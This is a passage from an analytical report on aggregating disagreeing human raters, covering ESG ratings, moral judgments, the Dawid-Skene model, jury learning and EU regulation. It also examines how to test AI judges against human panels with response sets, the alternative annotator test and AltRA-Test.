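Their follow-up, *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, compared 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. In one scenario, someone flips a switch to divert a runaway boxcar from five people to a track where it kills one. In another, someone stops the boxcar by pushing a hiker in front of it. When respondents read about the switch first, 24% rated the two actions as equally good or bad, compared with 45% when they read about the push first. This order effect was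 not reliably smaller among the philosophers.

Wording mattered even more. Respondents chose between a programme that would certainly save some of the people threatened by a disaster and a gamble that might save all or none. Among philosophers, 79% chose the gamble when the question gave the number who would die, but only 32% did when it gave the same outcomes as the number who would be saved. The figures for non-philosophers were 83% and 43%.

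Schwitzgebel and Cushman looked for a kind of expertise that would protect people from these effects but didn't find one. Half of the respondents had to wait 15 seconds before answering and were told to consider other ways of describing the case, but this made no difference to the size of the effects. Familiarity with the dilemmas and a stable prior opinion made no difference either. Among professors specialising in ethics, the share who rated a pair of boxcar cases equally rose from 26% to 56% depending on the order. The sample of 99 specialists was too small to show that they are more easily swayed, but nothing suggested that they were less so.

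Some of the evidence is more favorable to philosophers. The 2012 study found that order also changed which general principles they endorsed, but the follow-up failed to replicate this. *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* (Horvath and Wiegmann, 2021) tested five framing effects and found that one, the choice between the words "saved" and "killed", significantly influenced laypeople but not philosophers. Wiegmann conceded that this result would not remain significant after correcting for the testing of several scenarios, and the overall effect was not significantly smaller for philosophers. Other research suggests that philosophers are unusually good at evaluating arguments, so they may reason better than most people without having steadier first reactions.

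These experiments test whether verdicts are stable, not whether they are right. They are a good reason not to treat one philosopher's quick verdict as a reference rating, but a weaker reason to exclude philosophers from a panel, because a tester can shuffle the order of the cases for each rater, vary the wording and average the results.

### Conflicts of interest

Competent raters may still be unsuitable because of who owns the agency they work for. Tang, Yan and Yao (2025), in *The Determinants of ESG Ratings*, studied companies that shared a large shareholder with the rating agency KLD. KLD gave these "sister firms" higher ratings than other companies, especially when the shareholder owned a larger stake in KLD. The shareholder stands to gain because better ratings for the companies in its funds can attract more investors, which brings in more fees.

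Tang and colleagues think that a conflict of interest best explains the higher ratings KLD gave its sister firms, though they don't claim to have proved it. Agencies without the connection didn't rate these firms higher, and sister firms that started with high ratings from KLD tended to perform worse later. The shareholder might also pass on information that helps KLD rate the firms accurately, or press the firms to behave better. Tang and colleagues found modest evidence that information passes through shared owners and little evidence that pressure from owners explains the ratings. The study covers only one agency, in the early years of the market.

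This kind of disagreement comes from a conflict of interest, not from values. An analyst can defend the view that lobbying is irrelevant, but nobody would defend giving companies a better grade because they share an owner with the rater. A tester could therefore leave out KLD's ratings of its sister firms and keep the rest. Otherwise an AI trained on the ratings might learn to favour the same companies, even without the rater's incentive to do so.

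### Averages and votes

After choosing the raters, a tester has to combine their ratings. Every method assumes something about the truth, and most reduce some raters' influence.

| Method | What it assumes about truth | Who loses influence |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | One true score, with errors that cancel out | Moderate raters, because extreme scores pull harder |
| Median | One true score, with most raters close to it | A minority, however strongly it disagrees |
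| Majority vote | One true verdict, which most raters get right | Whoever is outvoted |
| Dawid-Skene model, which estimates each rater's accuracy | One true verdict, with independent errors | Raters whose verdicts look like errors |
| A separate model of each rater | No shared truth | Nobody, until someone combines the predictions |
| A chosen jury | No shared truth | Anyone without a seat |

Suppose ten analysts rate a mine out of 100. Six consider only what happens at the mine and give it 70. The other four also consider lobbying, and give the mine 20 because the company fought a water law. The mean is 50, a score that none of the analysts would give. The median is 70, the score the six gave. If the four were so angry about the lobbying that they gave the mine 0, the mean would fall to 42 and the median would stay at 70.

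Majority voting works well when raters make independent mistakes about a question with one correct answer. If three raters are each right 80% of the time, their majority is right about 90% of the time. When raters apply different standards, a vote only shows which standard is more common on the panel. *The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review of research on data labelling, argues that majority voting on subjective questions such as safety silences minorities by treating their disagreement as noise.

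### How the Dawid-Skene model works

Majority voting also gives a careless rater the same say as a careful one. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, proposed a model that, like cultural consensus theory, estimates each rater's accuracy without any known answers. They had medical records in mind, but the method is the same for companies:

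1. Make a first guess at the probability that each company deserves a pass, such as the share of raters who passed it.
2. Treat these guesses as correct. Work out what share of companies deserve a pass, and how often each rater passes deserving companies and fails undeserving ones.
3. Use those rates to recalculate the probability for each company, so that accurate raters count for more.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the numbers stop changing.

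For the third step, one calculates a weight for each possible truth:

weight = share of companies with that truth × the chance of rater 1's verdict given that truth × the chance of rater 2's verdict × ...

The probability that a company deserves a pass is the weight for "pass" divided by the sum of the two weights. Multiplying the chances together is valid only if raters' errors are independent given the true answer, an assumption that *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) states explicitly.

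The model works well when each item has a right answer. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) tested it on simulated labels, where the right answers were known. With three labels per item from a mixture of expert and mediocre annotators, it recovered 88.7% of the answers, compared with 85.4% for majority voting. Its advantage grew to about 9 to 11 percentage points when annotators made one kind of mistake more often than the other, because the model estimates a separate error rate for each kind.

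### Six raters against four

Now suppose the ten analysts pass or fail 100 companies. The six still ignore lobbying, and the four fail any company that lobbies against environmental laws. Everyone applies their standard perfectly. The table shows the Dawid-Skene model's results for two samples of companies.

| | Sample 1 | Sample 2 |
|---|---|---|
| All ten analysts pass | 50 | 65 |
| All ten analysts fail | 20 | 5 |
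| Six pass and four fail | 30 | 30 |
| Probability that a disputed company deserves a pass: first guess | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| After one round | 0.79 | 0.08 |
| After two rounds | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| Final verdict on disputed companies | Pass | Fail |

In the first sample, the first guess treats the 30 disputed companies as 18 that deserve a pass and 12 that don't. That makes 68 deserving companies and 32 undeserving ones altogether. The four seem to fail 18 of the 68 deserving companies, or 26.5%, and the six seem to pass 12 of the 32 undeserving ones, or 37.5%. Neither group seems to make the opposite mistake, so the weights for a disputed company are:

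- **Deserves a pass:** 0.68 × 0.265⁴ = 0.0033
- **Deserves a fail:** 0.32 × 0.375⁶ = 0.0009

The probability of "pass" is therefore 0.0033 / 0.0042, or 0.79. Further rounds lower the estimated accuracy of the four raters and raise that of the six, until the probability of "pass" is effectively 1. The model ends up estimating that each of the four wrongly fails 30 of the 80 good companies, although none of them has made a mistake by their own standard.

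In the second sample, the same thing happens to the six. Nobody has changed their standard, but the model now counts the six as lenient raters who pass 30 of the 35 bad companies, because they fail only five companies. If each of the six missed 86% of bad companies, all six would often miss the same one. If each of the four wrongly failed 32% of good companies at random, all four would wrongly fail the same one only about 1% of the time. The model therefore favours whichever standard makes the verdicts look less like a coincidence, even if only a minority holds it, and this has no bearing on whether lobbying matters.

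The problem arises because the model assumes that the four make independent errors, when they fail the same companies because they share a rule. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) reports a real case in human ratings of chatbot safety, where the model treated legitimate disagreement as incompetence and put most of the probability on "unsafe". According to the paper, the algorithm was working as designed, since it is meant to recover a single truth.

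A tester can look for this problem before fitting the model. In the first sample, analysts with the same standard agree on every company and those with different standards agree on only 70%, so the two groups are obvious. The tester could then fit the model within each group to identify analysts who are careless by that group's standard.

### A Bayesian evaluation of language models

Skorski and Landowska (2025), in *Beyond Human Judgment*, used a version of the Dawid-Skene model to compare AI with people. Nearly 700 people made more than 250,000 annotations of over 100,000 tweets, Reddit comments and pieces of news text. They marked whether each text expressed care, fairness, loyalty, authority or sanctity, the five values in Moral Foundations Theory. The study therefore tests whether AI can detect moral values in a text, not whether it can tell right from wrong.

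The evaluation is Bayesian because it starts from prior assumptions and updates them with the data. It makes the mild assumption that annotators are more often right than wrong. Skorski and Landowska added each AI model to the data as one more annotator and estimated its error rates along with everyone else's. Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 Maverick typically ranked in the best quarter of annotators. On average, AI missed 19% of the moral values in the texts, while people missed 53%. But AI marked values that weren't there slightly more often, in 16% of cases compared with 10% for people.

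These error rates make sense only if each text has one correct set of values. One comment asked whether Emmanuel Macron, the French president, should "dispose of the Algerian dictator". No human annotator found any moral language in it, but Claude marked care, fairness and authority, reasoning among other things that the word "dictator" suggests concern for people who need protection. Skorski and Landowska count these values as missed by the annotators. But the annotators and Claude could equally have disagreed about how much a reader should infer, with the annotators being stricter. As in the second sample above, the model can give annotators a high rate of missed cases because they apply a stricter standard.

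The AI's answers may also have influenced the ground truth that the model used to evaluate them. The news texts had only about 1.3 human annotations each, so an AI's answer could be a large part of the evidence about what a text expressed. Skorski and Landowska asked an independent expert to check posts in which AI had found much more moral content than people had, and the expert sided with the AI in most cases. This is useful outside evidence, but one expert may apply only one standard, and checking only those posts couldn't reveal values that people noticed and AI missed. The model could have allowed for differences between groups of annotators, but most of the data lacked information about their backgrounds.

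### Modelling each rater and choosing a jury

One can also predict what each rater would say instead of looking for a shared truth. An early program, MedEthEx, learned to imitate a medical ethicist from the ethicist's verdicts on sample cases. According to *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment*, it couldn't learn from two ethicists who disagreed, because it needed one definite answer for every case.

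Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, built a system that predicts how individual raters will judge a comment. They used 107,620 social media comments, each rated for toxicity from 0 to 4 by five people. The system learns from the comment, the rater's demographic group and the rater's earlier ratings, much as a film site predicts what a customer will like. Its predictions of individual ratings were off by 0.61 points on average, compared with 0.90 for a standard classifier that gives the same answer for everybody. A version that used raters' demographic groups but not their earlier ratings was off by 0.81, closer to the standard classifier than to the full system.

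The standard classifier was also less accurate for some groups of raters than for others. Its average error was 1.12 points for Black raters and 0.83 for Asian raters. With individual models, the errors were 0.65 and 0.62.

Gordon and colleagues let the user choose a jury to decide what to do with a comment, because predicting everyone's rating doesn't settle that. The user might fill twelve seats with six women and six men, or include more women when a comment is about women. The system draws many juries that fit the description, predicts each juror's rating and averages the ratings within each jury. The verdict is the median of those averages. The system can also find the smallest change to the jury that would reverse the verdict. In the lobbying example, a jury of three analysts who ignore lobbying and two who don't would pass a disputed company, but replacing one of the three with an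 analyst who considers lobbying would fail it.

Gordon and colleagues asked 18 moderators of online communities to design juries, and could analyse the choices of 16. The moderators' juries had 2.9 times as many non-White members as the original pool of raters, and the system's verdicts differed from the standard classifier's on 14% of comments. Some of that difference may come from better prediction rather than from the new juries, because the system was also more accurate than the classifier when both predicted the average of the same raters. The 14% figure also doesn't measure whether the verdicts improved.

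A jury makes the choice of raters visible, but it gives a lot of power to whoever chooses the jurors. The jurors are also predictions of real raters, so they can't hear each other's arguments or object to how the system imitates them.

### One merged score or a verdict for each standard

A tester or agency could instead report that the disputed company passes if lobbying doesn't count and fails if it does. An investor who cares about lobbying can act on that. A merged score of 50 could mean that all the raters consider the company mediocre, or that some admire it and others reject it.

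Merged scores are popular for good reasons. A fund manager has to make a single decision about whether to buy a company's shares, and few people want to read several verdicts on each of 900 companies. If verdicts were reported separately, companies could also advertise the most favorable one. Someone would still have to decide which standards to include, since a rater's preference for sister firms shouldn't be reported as a standard. A reasonable minimum is that raters state a standard in advance, apply it consistently and have no financial interest in the result.

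Publishing a verdict for each standard resembles a proposal that Elster discusses, in which moral experts tell politicians only what follows from values the politicians already hold. Elster objects that a set of values rarely settles what to do in a particular case. Two analysts who both care about lobbying could still disagree about whether one campaign against a water law should outweigh a good safety record. Separate verdicts would reduce, but not remove, the disagreement that a score hides.

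An AI rater can easily produce the extra verdicts by assessing the same company once under each standard. A tester can then compare each verdict with those of human raters who hold that standard.

### How the EU deals with disagreement

The EU's regulation on ESG ratings requires disclosure rather than a common method. Agencies can still contradict each other, but investors should be able to see more of the reasons. *ESG Ratings Regulation*, from the Austrian regulator FMA, lists the regulation's aims as more transparency, comparability and quality.

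If Berg and colleagues are right that weights account for 6% of the disagreement between environmental, social and governance (ESG) scores, publishing the weights will explain only a little of it. Details of what agencies measure, and how, should be more useful. A&O Shearman's *Delegated Regulations on transparency and integrity of ESG rating activities* (2026) reports that the European Commission has specified what agencies must disclose in Delegated Regulation 2026/871, published on 28 July 2026.

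Agencies already operating when the regulation took effect in July 2026 are still in transition. According to Linklaters' *ESMA issues statement on publication or distribution of ESG ratings*, all but small agencies had to notify their supervisor, the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), by 2 August if they wanted to continue, and apply for authorisation or recognition by 2 November. ESMA's *ESG Rating Providers* explains that agencies go on its register temporarily after notifying it. A place on the register in late 2026 therefore doesn't necessarily mean that ESMA has approved an agency.

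A companion rule, Delegated Regulation 2026/872, requires agencies to separate rating from their other activities. This should help if, for example, an agency also sells advice to the companies it rates. But it doesn't remove the conflict that Tang and colleagues found at KLD, in which a shareholder owns part of both the agency and a rated company.

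## Comparing an AI with a panel that has no agreed answer

A tester can compare the AI with the human raters by counting how often it matches their majority label. This method works well enough when the raters agree about a company, but when they disagree, it counts a defensible minority verdict as an error. The total is also hard to interpret, because nobody knows in advance what a good total would be.

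### What counts as a good match rate

A perfect candidate scores 100% on a test with an answer key, but competent human raters score less than that against a majority label, by an amount that depends on how divided they are. As Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) point out in *ALTRA-TEST*, a tester who doesn't know how well competent humans score can't tell whether an AI's score is good or poor.

Comparing the AI's score with a human one helps only if the two figures measure the same thing. Suppose three raters pass or fail many companies, and pairs of them agree on 88% of the companies on average. They must then split 2–1 on 18% of the companies, so each rater matches the majority label on 94% on average. An AI that matches the label on 88% therefore does worse than a typical rater, even though its score equals the raters' rate of agreement with each other. This is a reason for caution about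 results like those of Machidon and colleagues, where the AI models' agreement with the label was about the same as the annotators' agreement with each other.

Human raters also have an unfair advantage over the AI, because each rater's vote helps decide the majority label. If three raters choose labels by tossing coins, each matches the majority label 75% of the time, while an AI that tosses a coin matches it 50% of the time. A fair comparison leaves one rater out of the panel and measures how well that rater and the AI each agree with the others.

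### The human ceiling for scores

For scores such as ESG ratings, one can calculate the ceiling. Suppose each agency's rating is the sum of a part that all agencies share and a part of its own, and that the agencies' own parts are unrelated to each other. The correlation between two agencies then equals the fraction of the variation that they share, which is 0.54 for Berg and colleagues' six agencies. An AI that tracked the shared part perfectly would correlate with any one agency at the square root of 0.54, or about 0.73. This is higher than 0.54 because only one agency's own part lowers the correlation, instead of two.

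| | Correlation with one agency | Correlation with the average of six |
|---|---|---|
| An AI as good as a typical agency | 0.54 | 0.69 |
| An AI that tracks the shared part perfectly | 0.73 | 0.94 |

A correlation of 0.70 between an AI's ratings and Moody's is close to the highest that an AI without Moody's own quirks could achieve. It also exceeds the typical correlation between agencies. That doesn't make the AI wiser than the agencies, since averaging several of their ratings would produce a similarly high correlation.

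An AI can exceed a correlation of 0.73 with one agency by copying that agency's quirks, and a perfect copy would reach 1. But it can't copy all six agencies at once. Because the agencies' ratings have an average correlation of 0.54 with each other, no set of ratings can have an average correlation above 0.79 with the six. The plain average of their ratings reaches that limit.

The 0.73 depends on the agencies' own parts being unrelated, which is doubtful when they read the same company reports. Suppose again that 0.14 of the 0.54 comes from a shared, undeserved preference for large companies. An AI that judged conduct perfectly, without this preference, would correlate with a single agency at the square root of 0.40, or 0.63. An AI that also had the preference could reach 0.73, so the less accurate AI would score higher.

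The rater effect also means that an agency's idiosyncratic judgments in different categories are not independent. A tester who compares an AI with that agency on ten categories for each of 924 companies has 9,240 comparisons, but far fewer independent pieces of evidence. If several agencies form the same impression of a company from the same press coverage, they will also share some of the rater effect. An AI trained on that coverage would then score well by reproducing the shared impression rather than by judging each category on its merits.

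### When a rater would accept more than one verdict

So far, each rater has had one verdict in mind. On an indeterminate item, a rater may consider two verdicts defensible and have to pick one. For example, a rater asked whether safety improved at the mine where injuries halved but deaths rose could defend either "yes" or "no".

Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) studied how this forced choice affects tests of AI raters in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*. (The three-step recipe in the first section comes from an earlier draft of their paper.) They propose instead letting raters mark every answer they consider defensible, which they call a response set.

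Suppose human analysts and an AI all consider both answers about the mine defensible, but the humans say "no" when in doubt and the AI says "yes". If they must choose one answer, the AI never matches the humans, although they agree completely that both are defensible. Raters can also give the same answer while disagreeing, as when one analyst is sure that safety got worse and another considers both answers defensible.

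Collecting more forced choices won't reveal each rater's response set, meaning all the answers that rater finds acceptable. If 60% of analysts say "no" and 40% say "yes", each analyst may be certain, or all of them may accept both answers. Guerdan and colleagues prove that response sets can be recovered from forced choices only if the task is fully specified, so that each rater accepts only one answer.

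What the tester lacks is the chance that a rater who chose one answer would also have accepted the other. Suppose four out of ten raters call a chatbot's reply toxic. If 30% of those who chose "not toxic" would also accept "toxic", the share of raters who would accept "toxic" is:

0.4 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.58

A developer who wants to block replies that at least half of people could reasonably call toxic should block this one, even though its majority label is "not toxic". In the draft, Guerdan and colleagues estimated this chance for several AI models on a toxicity task, with results from 0.04 for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 0.44 for Mistral Small. Two models that would accept the same labels for a reply could therefore give different answers when forced to choose one.

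They then tested which measure of agreement is best for choosing an AI judge, using 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models. The tasks included judging whether text was toxic, fluent or factually consistent. The main measures were:

| Measure | What it compares |
|---|---|
| Hit rate | The AI's usual verdict and the majority label |
| Kappa and alpha | The same verdicts, with a correction for chance |
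| KL divergence and similar measures | How often humans and the AI choose each verdict when they must pick one |
| Coverage | The AI's verdict and the set of verdicts that enough humans accept |
| Mean squared error on response sets | How often humans and the AI accept each verdict when they can mark several |

For the last measure, suppose 90% of analysts accept "no" for the mine and 50% accept "yes", while the AI accepts "no" in 80% of repeated runs and "yes" in 60%. Each squared difference is 0.01, so the error is 0.02. The tester averages this error over all items. This measure led to the best choice of judge at every level of indeterminacy that Guerdan and colleagues tried. KL divergence, calculated in one direction, was the best of the forced-choice measures and did almost as well when indeterminacy was low.

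Guerdan and colleagues' main result is that the usual measures can select an AI judge that performs up to 31% worse than one selected with response sets. They rank the judges by an agreement measure and test the top one on a practical task. One task is blocking bad content, scored by how often the judge and the humans make the same decision. The other is estimating how common a property is, scored by how far the judge's estimate is from the human one. The 31% is the performance lost by picking the wrong judge for the task, not the share of items the judge gets wrong.

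For example, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet on one forced-choice measure of judging fluency, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave a better estimate of how many texts were fluent. Choosing GPT-3.5 Turbo increased the error in that estimate by 0.28 on a scale from 0 to 1, which Guerdan and colleagues describe as 28%. Their draft also includes a toxicity example with a loss of 34.5%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the better hit rate in that example, but Mistral Small would have made blocking decisions more like those of humans.

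These losses depend partly on an assumption. The human data contained only forced choices, so Guerdan and colleagues didn't know which other answers the humans would have accepted, and they tried a range of values taken from the AI models. The 31% figure is therefore a good reason to worry about forced choice, but not an estimate of the typical loss.

A tester can avoid much of the problem with little extra work. Adding a clearly defined "maybe" or "tie" option gives undecided raters an answer that fits. If forced-choice ratings already exist, collecting both forced-choice answers and response sets for about 100 items is enough to estimate response sets for the rest. In the experiments, this worked almost as well as having response sets for every item.

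Response sets are less useful when raters have different values. An analyst who thinks no cigarette seller deserves a good grade will mark only "fail", and a colleague who disagrees may mark only "pass". Guerdan and colleagues also assume that raters with the same response set choose among its answers in the same way, which is doubtful if some raters are habitually strict. Their method needs a fixed list of answers, so it doesn't apply directly to scores from 1 to 100.

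### The alternative annotator test

Agreement measures can rank AI raters, but a developer also needs to know whether the best one is good enough to use. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a test with a yes-or-no answer. It asks whether using the AI is at least as good as hiring another human rater, given that the AI is cheaper. It needs at least three human raters, and 50 to 100 items are often enough:

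1. Leave out one human rater.
2. For each item, find the share of the other raters who gave the same verdict as the AI, and the share who gave the same verdict as the rater left out.
3. Count how often the AI's share is at least as high as the rater's, and how often the rater's is at least as high as the AI's. Ties count for both.
4. Subtract an allowance for cost from the rater's result.
5. Use a t-test to check whether the AI's result is higher than the reduced human one by more than chance would explain.
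6. Repeat this for every rater, with a correction for running several tests, and find the share of raters whom the AI beats.

The AI passes if it beats at least half of the raters. For numerical scores, the second step uses the distance from the other raters' scores instead of the share who match.

Calderon and colleagues set the allowance at 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for trained annotators and 0.1 for online workers, because experts are more expensive. An AI can therefore "beat" a rater without being as good. Suppose an AI does at least as well as a psychiatrist on 75% of replies, and the psychiatrist does at least as well as the AI on 85%. The psychiatrist is better, but 0.75 is higher than 0.85 - 0.20, so the AI would win with a few hundred replies. A developer may accept this loss of quality when labelling restaurant reviews, but it is harder to defend when the replies are about suicide.

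At least one of six models passed on nine of the ten datasets tested, though sometimes only with carefully written prompts. The models are now old, so their pass rates are weak evidence about current models, but the variation within tasks is more informative. In one dataset, experts judged the emotional support that chatbots gave to queer young people. GPT-4o beat three of the four experts overall. On individual aspects, all the models passed for sensitivity, only one or two passed on each of five others, and none passed on the remaining four. A model can therefore pass overall and still fail on the aspect that matters most.

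Calderon and colleagues also prove that an AI does best on this test by always giving the majority verdict, even though the test seems to avoid relying on a majority label. Such an AI ties with the left-out rater when that rater agrees with the majority, and otherwise agrees with more of the remaining raters than the left-out rater does.

### A version for panels without shared raters

The alternative annotator test needs raters who have all judged the same items, so that each can be compared with the rest. Large projects often don't have such raters. Online workers may rate only five items, and some datasets don't record who gave which rating. Omar and colleagues found that 11 of the 20 datasets they used didn't meet the requirements of existing tests.

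The AltRA-Test, published in November 2026, can be run without knowing who the raters are. It draws a random sample of items, with repeats allowed, and picks a few human ratings for each, usually three. It then replaces one of them with the AI's rating and measures the panel's agreement before and after the swap, using Krippendorff's alpha. The test repeats this many times, and the AI passes if it reduces agreement by less than a set margin in at least 95% of the draws.

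The margin depends on how much the humans disagree:

margin = 0.1 × (1 - human alpha)

The test allows the AI to lower the humans' alpha by 0.04 if that alpha is 0.60, but by only 0.01 if it is 0.90. The margin is smaller for larger panels, because one rating has less influence on the total. This replaces Calderon and colleagues' fixed allowances, and it seems an improvement, because a careless replacement can reduce agreement more when people agree closely. The test also gives one answer for a typical rater instead of the share of raters the AI beats.

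Omar and colleagues ran simulations in which they knew whether the AI was more or less accurate than the humans. Their test made more correct decisions than the alternative annotator test, even when all the raters had judged every item. On real data, 18 AI models passed in 71 of 201 model-dataset combinations (35%). Choosing the best of several prompts for each combination raised this to 47%, though trying several prompts gives a model more chances to pass by luck.

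They recommend using the test only when human alpha is at least 0.2, because below that there is hardly any shared view for an AI to preserve. In Jafari and colleagues' study, the three psychiatrists' ratings would qualify for active listening, with an alpha of 0.21, but for none of the other seven factors. A developer therefore couldn't use the test to justify replacing those psychiatrists in rating harm or correctness, which seems right.

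### An AI that always sides with the majority

Both tests have a problem when the raters hold different standards. Return to the ten analysts, of whom six ignore lobbying (standard X) and four fail any company that lobbies against environmental laws (standard Y). They all pass 50 companies, all fail 20 and split on 30. One AI always follows X and another always follows Y. Here is how the alternative annotator test compares them with the analysts on a disputed company:

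| Standard the AI follows | Analyst left out | Others who match the AI | Others who match the analyst |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | One of the six | 5 of 9 | 5 of 9 |
| X | One of the four | 6 of 9 | 3 of 9 |
| Y | One of the six | 4 of 9 | 5 of 9 |
| Y | One of the four | 3 of 9 | 3 of 9 |

Both AIs apply their standard without a mistake, but only the one that follows X passes. It ties with each of the six and does better than each of the four, so with the allowance it beats all ten analysts. It gets this perfect result without ever giving the verdict that four of the ten analysts would give on a disputed company. The AI that follows Y does worse than each of the six on 30% of companies, which is more than the allowance of 0.2, so it beats only the four and fails.

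Calderon and colleagues say that an AI is less likely to pass when human raters disagree a lot, which they say can help reveal subjective tasks. That is true if the raters are inconsistent, because it is then unclear who agrees better with whom. But here the raters disagree systematically, and the AI that follows X passes easily.

The AltRA-Test gives a stranger result, shown in the table as the expected alpha for panels of three. The table includes these 100 companies and the second sample from the previous section, in which the ten analysts all pass 65 companies, all fail 5 and split on 30.

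| Panel | 50 pass, 20 fail, 30 disputed | 65 pass, 5 fail, 30 disputed |
|---|---|---|
| Three analysts | 0.63 | 0.43 |
| Two analysts and the AI that follows X | 0.67 | 0.41 |
| Two analysts and the AI that follows Y | 0.63 | 0.51 |

Given enough companies, both AIs would pass in both samples, because neither lowers agreement by more than the margin. Omar and colleagues suggest comparing AIs on the same dataset by the agreement of the mixed panel. A tester doing this would prefer the AI that follows X in the first sample and the one that follows Y in the second, because alpha corrects for chance. When few companies fail, two raters who fail the same company are unlikely to have done so by chance, so an AI that also fails it raises alpha more. Which standard looks better therefore depends on the mix of companies, as it does with the Dawid-Skene model.

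Swapping one rater for an AI is also a much smaller change than the one a developer usually has in mind, which is replacing the whole panel. On disputed companies, replacing one of three ratings with that of the AI that follows X reduces the average share of "fail" verdicts from 40% to 27%. Using only the AI reduces it to zero. A test of the swap therefore can't show that replacing the panel is harmless.

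### Testing within each group

Omar and colleagues acknowledge that an AI can pass the test while disagreeing with a smaller group of raters. When the aim is to represent different perspectives, they propose running the test separately for each group, using panels drawn only from that group.

This works well in the lobbying example. The AI that follows X agrees with all six analysts who ignore lobbying. When each of the four who count lobbying is left out in turn, the AI contradicts the other three on every disputed company, while the analyst left out agrees with them. The AI therefore beats none of the four in the alternative annotator test. It also fails the AltRA-Test with this group, because the four agree perfectly, which makes the margin zero. The tester can report that the AI is a good substitute for analysts who ignore lobbying but a bad one for those who count it.

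However, the tester has to know what the groups are. Omar and colleagues give demographic attributes as an example, but Gordon and colleagues' results for toxicity ratings suggest that these may have little to do with the standards people apply. The tester would do better to ask analysts in advance whether they consider lobbying, or to group them by their verdicts. A tester who groups them by verdict should use some companies to form the groups and others to test the AI, since chance patterns in the same data could otherwise look like real groups.

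Each group also needs at least three raters, so Jafari and colleagues' panel, which had one psychiatrist for each philosophy of care, is too small for this kind of test.

A large allowance can also undermine the group test. Suppose analysts dispute 120 of 400 companies, and an AI follows group X on a random half of those 120 and group Y on the other half. It then does worse than an analyst in either group on 60 companies, or 15% of the 400. With the expert allowance of 0.2, it would pass the alternative annotator test in both groups, even though no analyst rates companies that way. A tester who cares about the disputed cases should make the allowance much smaller than the share of items in dispute, or test the AI on those items alone.

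With a small allowance, an AI that gives one verdict per company cannot pass in both groups, because the groups reach opposite verdicts on 30% of companies. An AI can pass in both only if it gives a separate verdict under each group's standard. Otherwise, its users have to choose which group it should agree with.

### Agreeing with people as well as they agree with each other

Researchers have put many published AI raters through only a simpler test, comparing the agreement between AI and humans with the agreement among humans. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) did this for *EUDAIMONIA*, a benchmark for whether chatbots encourage unhealthy attachment. Its 969 opening messages are all taken or adapted from real conversations with ChatGPT. Claude Opus 4.6 checks whether a chatbot's replies break any of nine rules, such as those against flattery, inventing personal experiences and failing to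 say it is an AI when a user seems to think otherwise. There are 3,147 checks in all. Kappa was 0.71 between the AI judge and humans, and 0.76 between humans.

The AI judge therefore agrees with a human annotator nearly as well as another human would, but its agreement isn't close to the maximum. If the annotators find violations about equally often, kappa works much like a correlation, so a judge that matched their shared view perfectly would reach about 0.87, the square root of 0.76. A single human seems to match that view slightly better than the AI.

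The AI and the humans can have similar kappas and still make different mistakes. Different annotators overlook different things, so some of their errors cancel out over thousands of checks. If a single AI judge consistently overlooks a subtle kind of flattery, chatbots that use that kind will look better than they are. Claude Opus 4.6 also helped select the messages by finding violations in older models' replies, so violations it couldn't recognise were less likely to enter the benchmark.

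Huang and colleagues partly address this by repeating the evaluation with GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro as judges. The ranking of chatbots hardly changed, with a rank correlation of at least 0.96. This is good evidence that the ranking doesn't depend on the peculiarities of one judge, although all three judges could miss the same failures. It is weaker evidence for the exact failure rates, such as Grok-4.7's 13.8% of checks, because all the rates could be too low without changing the ranking.

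The humans may agree fairly well partly because the rules settle some disputes in advance. Two of the psychiatrists in Jafari and colleagues' study disagreed about whether a chatbot must remind users that it is an AI. Huang and colleagues' rules require the reminder whenever a user shows signs of treating the chatbot as a real person, so two annotators can agree that a reply breaks the rule even if one of them thinks the rule is too strict. A kappa of 0.71 is therefore evidence that the AI can apply these rules roughly as people do, but it doesn't show that the rules are good. Someone who thinks a lonely user is better off with an affectionate chatbot would reject several of them.

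## What tests of AI raters have found: same verdicts, different reasons

Two raters may fail the same mining company for different reasons. If one objects to its pollution of a river and the other to its lobbying, they will disagree about a company that pollutes but doesn't lobby. Comparing verdicts alone doesn't reveal this difference, so some researchers also compare the reasons that people and AI models give.

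### Matching verdicts and matching principles

Machidon and colleagues drew their 500 scenarios equally from five domains: everyday right and wrong, duties and excuses, justice, overall welfare, and character. The three leading models matched the human majority on 88.3% to 88.9% of scenarios, and four smaller models that anyone can download matched it on 78.5% to 85.9%.

The human annotators agreed with one another on 88.1% of scenarios, but that figure compares individuals with each other, not with a majority. A fair comparison would use how often a model agrees with a single annotator, which depends on where the model departs from the majority. A leading model would agree with a single annotator about 90% of the time if it departed from the majority only on scenarios that split the annotators 2–1, and about 83% of the time if it did so only on unanimous ones. The models could therefore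 be slightly better substitutes for an annotator than another annotator would be, or clearly worse.

The paper's kappas, about 0.85 for the leading models and 0.76 for the humans, don't settle this. With two possible verdicts, 89% agreement can't give a kappa above about 0.78. The 0.85 probably comes from pooling the five domains. Their verdicts have different names, so pooling makes chance agreement look less likely than it is.

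Match rates also varied by domain. Claude Sonnet 4.5 matched the majority on 94% of excuses but only 82% of justice scenarios. In one justice scenario, a man thinks he deserves a customer's recommendation because he sold the customer a nice truck. All three annotators found this reasonable, but the leading models didn't.

For everyday wrongs, the annotators and models also chose their reasons from ten principles, such as avoiding harm, honesty, keeping promises and respect. Machidon and colleagues measured overlap by dividing the number of principles that both raters chose by the number that either chose. If one rater chooses harm and honesty and another chooses harm and respect, the overlap is one-third. For questions that required a single reason, the figure is the share of matching choices.

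| Reason given | Two humans | Two leading models | A human and a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principles behind everyday wrongs | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.35 |
| Principles behind verdicts on excuses | 0.27 | 0.48 | 0.24 |
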